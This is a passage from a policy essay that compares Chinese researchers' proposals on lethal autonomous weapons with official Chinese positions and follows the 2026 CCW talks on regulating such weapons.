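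Zhu's proposals for China itself are a little more specific. He wants supervision graded by how officials use AI, a "negative list" for core areas of national security, and algorithm audits and ethical reviews. To deal with opacity, he recommends explainable AI and formal verification, which means mathematically proving that software meets its specification. These are domestic controls, but some could support diplomacy. For example, if China told other governments that its negative list barred AI from launching nuclear weapons, they would at least know what it had promised. Zhu doesn't suggest this or say what belongs on the list.

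### Where the CCW talks stand

The protocol that Long and Xu wanted in 2020 had a real chance in 2026. In 2023 CCW states had asked the GGE to draft elements of an instrument without deciding its legal status, and the group's Dutch chair developed a "rolling text". Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 76 states willing to negotiate on the basis of that text, 70 of them CCW members, and 130 that favored a legally binding instrument in general.

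The GGE adopted its final report in September. Human Rights Watch complained in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect all the progress made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, then formally proposed negotiating a new protocol. They wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft by the end, according to Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). Their proposal named no specific prohibitions and referred instead to the GGE's work.

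The decision fell to the CCW's Review Conference in Geneva, which opened on November 16, 2026. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text then got weaker. He works for Lex International, a group that supports a treaty, but his account includes the successive wordings:

| Time | Proposal under discussion |
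|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" and "protocol" in brackets, with weaker alternatives beside them |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | Negotiate an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal status left open |
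| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

States accepted the last version, and the experts will report back in 2028. About 100 countries had backed binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. EU diplomats said Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted, Stanciuc reports. France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts.

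The majority could not outvote the others because the CCW decides by consensus, which lets any one of its 128 members block an agreement (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", and a protocol remains possible. But states have not committed to a protocol or a ban, two of the four mechanisms in Long and Xu's plan.

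Løvold concludes that states serious about the problem will have to work outside the CCW. Supporters of bans on land mines and cluster munitions did so in 1997 and 2008, and China, Russia and the United States stayed out of both treaties. A treaty on LAWS made this way could set a standard for its members, but it would probably not bind the armies whose rivalry makes these weapons most dangerous. Long and Xu's proposal to work through the CCW keeps those powers in the talks but gives each of them a veto.

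## How closely does their work follow China's interests and official positions?

Long and Xu wrote their 2020 article on arms control under a project of the PLA's Office for International Military Cooperation, which handles the military's relations with foreign armed forces. Most of the article's advice to Beijing on how to approach the LAWS talks agrees with what the Chinese government says in public, especially where China has something to gain. But on verification and human judgment, Long and Xu ask for more than the government has offered.

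### Their advice to Beijing

Long and Xu make four main recommendations to China:

- *Lead through the UN.* China should take a leading part in making the rules and do so within the UN.
- *Define LAWS narrowly.* The term should cover only weapons that are fully autonomous and that nobody can stop once they have started.
- *Protect civilian AI.* Limits on weapons should not hold back civilian research and products.
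- *Keep developing military AI.* China needs its own capabilities in case arms control fails.

Zhu and Long say openly that the narrow definition serves China's interests. Chinese diplomats give a different reason for it in China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), submitted to the GGE. They argue that broader discussions create more disagreement and make any outcome less likely.

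Long and Xu's frankness is useful, but it doesn't reveal much about their private motives. Researchers working for a military office are expected to consider the national interest, as are researchers at defense institutes in other countries. Even authors who cared only about preventing a catastrophe would have to persuade PLA readers that arms control is good for China.

Long and Xu's advice that China use a definition few weapons would meet also conflicts with their praise, in the same article, for the ICRC's broad definition.

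The Harpy, an Israeli drone that China bought in the 1990s, searches for an enemy radar after launch and dives into it without human approval, so it is an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition. Under Long and Xu's definition, it counts only if nobody can stop it after launch. A manufacturer could take it outside the treaty by adding a way to call it back, even if it still selected targets the same way.

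A treaty could use the broad definition for the weapons it regulates and the narrow one for those it bans. But Long and Xu recommend the narrow one as the definition of LAWS itself. Weapons outside it would then not be covered by the treaty at all, even by milder rules on testing or supervision.

### Five features at once

China had already proposed a narrow definition in its 2018 position paper for the CCW. The forum post *China's position on autonomous weapons* quotes an academic summary of the five features that China considered essential to LAWS:

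- *Lethality:* the weapon carries a large enough charge to kill.
- *Autonomy:* no human intervenes or has control at any point during the task.
- *Impossibility of termination:* nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
- *Indiscriminate effect:* it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios or targets.
- *Evolution:* it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what humans expect.

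Long and Xu's definition uses autonomy and impossibility of termination. China published its list two years before their article, so the list cannot have come from them. Their definition is somewhat broader than China's because it does not require a weapon to be indiscriminate or able to learn.

In 2022 China proposed that states consider a ban on weapons with all five features. Such a ban would change very little. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks, so a weapon that kills regardless of its target is unlawful whether or not it can learn. Few commanders would want a weapon that attacks anyone, changes unpredictably and cannot be switched off. The Harpy would remain legal because it attacks only radars and doesn't learn. China suggested modelling the ban on the protocol on blinding lasers, which armies also had little need for.

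Lawfare, an American website on national security law, described the 2018 definition as very narrow. The academic article quoted in *China's position on autonomous weapons* also describes the threshold as very high, but reports that the Chinese delegates its authors interviewed did not see the definition as narrow. The delegates may have been sincere, since someone who pictures LAWS as machines beyond all human control might think the five features just describe such machines.

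The 2022 paper also leaves some weapons out of both its categories. It calls weapons with all five features "unacceptable" and says that "acceptable" weapons must always be under human control, with people able to suspend them at any time. A drone that nobody can recall, but that attacks only radars, fits neither category. China could close this gap by banning every weapon that doesn't meet its standard for "acceptable", which would make the ban much broader.

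China's first proposal for a ban was also limited, because it would have let states keep developing and building the weapons. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, describes the proposal in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018). On April 13, 2018, Chinese delegates said they wanted a new CCW protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, and stressed that the ban would apply only to use. On the same day, the Chinese air force released details of a contest to evaluate fully autonomous drone swarms.

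The timing is embarrassing, but the two announcements do not contradict each other. A drone swarm need not be lethal, and the protocol on blinding lasers also bans only use and transfer, not development. Still, a ban on use alone gives rivals little reassurance, because a state could stockpile the weapons and deploy them on the first day of a war.

### What the government says about human control

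Later official texts say less about bans and more about human control. In its *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called on states to keep weapons under human control and avoid using immature technologies that could have serious consequences. It repeated much of this in an April 2025 submission to the UN, *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security*, and also proposed testing AI systems according to their risk.

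In its November 2025 arms control white paper, China's State Council Information Office covers the same topics and pledges that China will not enter an AI arms race. Defense Ministry spokesman Jiang Bin was blunter on March 11, 2026, when a reporter asked him about the American military's use of AI against Venezuela and Iran. He warned against letting algorithms decide who lives and dies, and said that the disaster in *The Terminator* could become real.

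| Text | Human control | Ban | Room for military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and Xu, 2020 | People decide whether force is lawful and whether to take a life | Fully autonomous lethal weapons | China keeps developing it in case arms control fails |
| Chinese delegation, April 2018 | Not covered in the announcement | Use of fully autonomous lethal weapons | Ban would not cover development |
| Position paper, 2021 | Weapons under human control; efforts to let people suspend them at any time | None proposed | States may develop advanced weapons for legitimate defense |
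| CCW working paper, 2022 | Required for "acceptable" weapons | Weapons with all five features | Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous |
| UN submission, April 2025 | Weapons under human control; humans finally responsible | None proposed | Rules should not hinder innovation |
| White paper, November 2025 | All relevant weapons under human control | None proposed | China continues to build AI into its forces |
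| Defense Ministry, March 2026 | Humans must remain in charge | None proposed | Not discussed |

In the Defense Ministry's English text, Jiang says all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, but the Chinese text has only the more general principle that humans should lead in military uses of AI. The translator probably added a standard phrase, since the same commitment is in the white paper, and the difference is not evidence of a change in policy.

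Other parts of Long and Xu's advice match the official texts closely. China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted to CCW states that November, calls the convention the most appropriate forum for talks on LAWS and seeks a balance between military needs and humanitarian concerns. In 2022, China warned that general prohibitions could harm the peaceful use of technology, and Long and Xu have the same worry about civilian AI. China also wanted the GGE to distinguish weapons aimed at people from weapons aimed at equipment, as Long and Xu do.

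None of this shows that Long, Xu or Zhu influenced the government. The military office behind the 2020 project gave Long and Xu a possible way to influence policy, but an office can sponsor research without taking its advice. Zhu's 2025 proposals for graded supervision resemble the "tiered and categorized regulation" that the Foreign Ministry had called for in 2021, so if either borrowed the idea from the other, it was more likely Zhu. He and Long opposed giving machines power over life and death in 2019, seven years before Jiang did, but many other people had also opposed it before Jiang.

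### Where Long and Xu ask for more

The largest difference is over verification. Long and Xu want binding verification, whereas China proposed in 2022 that each country decide on its own measures for acceptable weapons according to its national situation. The other official texts on military AI do not propose inspections either.

Long and Xu were not simply repeating the official position on verification, which the Chinese government left out of its AI proposals. In the white paper, the government does support verification for a treaty on material for nuclear weapons and for the Biological Weapons Convention. It also reports that China had received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention by the end of 2024, more than any other member, and that 508 of them were at civilian industrial sites. The government may have left verification out of its AI proposals because software is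 so hard to inspect, or because it doesn't want foreigners looking at its weapons.

Long and Xu also set a higher standard for human judgment than the official texts do. Under those texts, a weapon could choose and attack targets by itself as long as a person could suspend it. An operator who watches 50 drones and could stop any of them might meet that test without making the legal and moral decisions that Long and Xu reserve for people. But Long and Xu would ban only fully autonomous weapons, so their ban would not enforce their standard.

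Their suggestions on transparency also go further than China's practice. As a party to Additional Protocol I, China must review the legality of new weapons. Gerald Mako, a researcher at the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, complains in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that Beijing reveals very little about how it conducts these reviews. He adds that other major powers are similarly secretive.

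### Zhu's program at home

Zhu's 2025 article is mainly about making China stronger. He wants an "independent and controllable" technology ecosystem that doesn't depend on foreign chips or foreign software frameworks for building AI. He also wants algorithms that people can understand and that keep working when an enemy interferes with them. Such algorithms would improve safety, but they would also make weapons more effective.

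Zhu recommends cooperation between military and civilian researchers. Researchers would solve problems that arise from security needs, and industry would turn the solutions into products. He expects this to benefit national security and the wider economy.

This makes Long and Xu's wish to protect civilian AI harder to grant. If civilian laboratories help solve military problems, a rule that exempts them also protects part of the weapons program. Foreign governments cite the same overlap to justify restricting chip exports to Chinese companies. In its 2021 position paper, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs objected to "man-made barriers" in science and technology. Beijing's case against such barriers would be stronger if it could show that civilian and military work were separate, but Zhu wants to bring them closer together.

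Alongside his graded supervision and "negative list," Zhu proposes a "secure and controllable" testing system that would give frontier researchers more freedom to experiment. Officials could, for example, let a laboratory test an unproven system under supervision before deciding whether the security services may use it. Zhu doesn't say who would run the tests or who could stop a project that failed them.

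He openly gives strategic reasons for China to help write international rules. He calls technical standards and governance rules a "new high ground for strategic jockeying among major powers" and says competition over them is really about who will dominate the future international order. He wants China to offer its own solutions at the UN, including on the control of military AI, and to promote its model of governance through the Digital Silk Road, its program of digital projects abroad. One stated purpose is to protect China's core interests.

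Diplomats would not usually describe their own proposals this way. Zhu also hopes for a "non-zero-sum" system of AI governance, in which one country's gain need not be another's loss, and he sees no conflict between this hope and the contest over rules. The two can be compatible, since countries that compete over a treaty's wording can all benefit from the treaty. But a foreign negotiator who had read Zhu's article would check each Chinese proposal for hidden advantages.

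### What the PLA is building

The government openly wants to build AI into its forces. In the white paper passage where it rejects an arms race, it also says that China "advances its military intelligence" and prepares for worst-case scenarios. "Military intelligence" here almost certainly means intelligentization, not spying. This policy is very close to Long and Xu's advice to keep developing military AI in case arms control fails.

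Kania (2020) found in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* that the PLA and China's defense industry were investing significantly in robotics, drone swarms and other uses of AI. The weapons they called autonomous or "intelligentized" built on China's existing strengths in uncrewed vehicles and missiles. She cautioned that it was difficult to evaluate how sophisticated these weapons were. For example, a manufacturer may call a drone "intelligent" because it can follow a programmed route, and buyers can't easily check the claim.

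RAND's more recent review of journals with PLA ties is good evidence that people connected to the PLA are working on the subject, and it suggests that Zhu's enthusiasm is ordinary. It is weaker evidence of how much autonomy China's weapons have, because researchers also write about systems they only hope to build. CSET also found that many Chinese defense scholars think the PLA lags behind, which is another reason not to assume that it already has the systems its researchers describe.

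China is clearly trying to build the kind of forces that Zhu describes. It is much more doubtful that China has fielded any weapon that its own five-part definition would ban, since hardly any army would want such a weapon.

### The dispute over motives

Mako thinks China's position carries little risk for Beijing, which can speak up for humanitarian principles while its definition of LAWS excludes many of the autonomous systems it is developing. He points out that China supports a binding treaty only "when conditions are ripe", which means after states agree on what LAWS are and which of them to regulate. A government that insists on a very narrow definition can delay that agreement for years.

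Some of China's other demands would also burden its rivals more than China. The 2021 position paper asks states not to seek "absolute military advantage", which only the strongest military power could achieve. Removing barriers to technology would help China get foreign chips, though Zhu wants it to stop depending on them. Jiang warned about algorithms in an answer criticizing the United States, and he said nothing about the PLA's systems.

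There are good reasons to think the fear of losing control is real. Bresnick found it throughout the writing of Chinese defense scholars, who had little need to impress foreign diplomats. It also fits the interests of the Chinese military, which places great weight on obedience. Zhu wrote in 2017 that command and control always tops the military's agenda, and a weapon that doesn't obey its commander threatens that control. China's leaders could therefore be sincere about wanting human control, even if their reasons are selfish.

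Other governments can also use China's official texts in negotiations. In 2022 China asked for more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution, and supported exchanges on reducing risk through case studies and scenario workshops. Negotiators could ask China, for instance, whether a weapon is still under human control when an enemy has jammed its radio link, and they would learn more from the answer than from another statement of principle.

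The United States has opposed a binding ban more openly than China has. In November 2025, 156 states supported a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for urgent work on an instrument. Mako notes that the United States and Russia voted against it, while China abstained. A year later, according to Løvold, Russia and the United States weakened the text at the CCW's Review Conference. His account of this does not mention China. Because Russia and the United States objected, China did not have to show whether it would have accepted the original proposal.

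China's hedging also does not show whether it sincerely wants arms control. A government that only wanted to restrain its rivals would call for limits and keep building weapons, but so would one that truly feared autonomous weapons, if it could not check what its rivals were doing and expected the talks to fail. Long and Xu's advice to prepare for failure is therefore compatible with a sincere wish for arms control.
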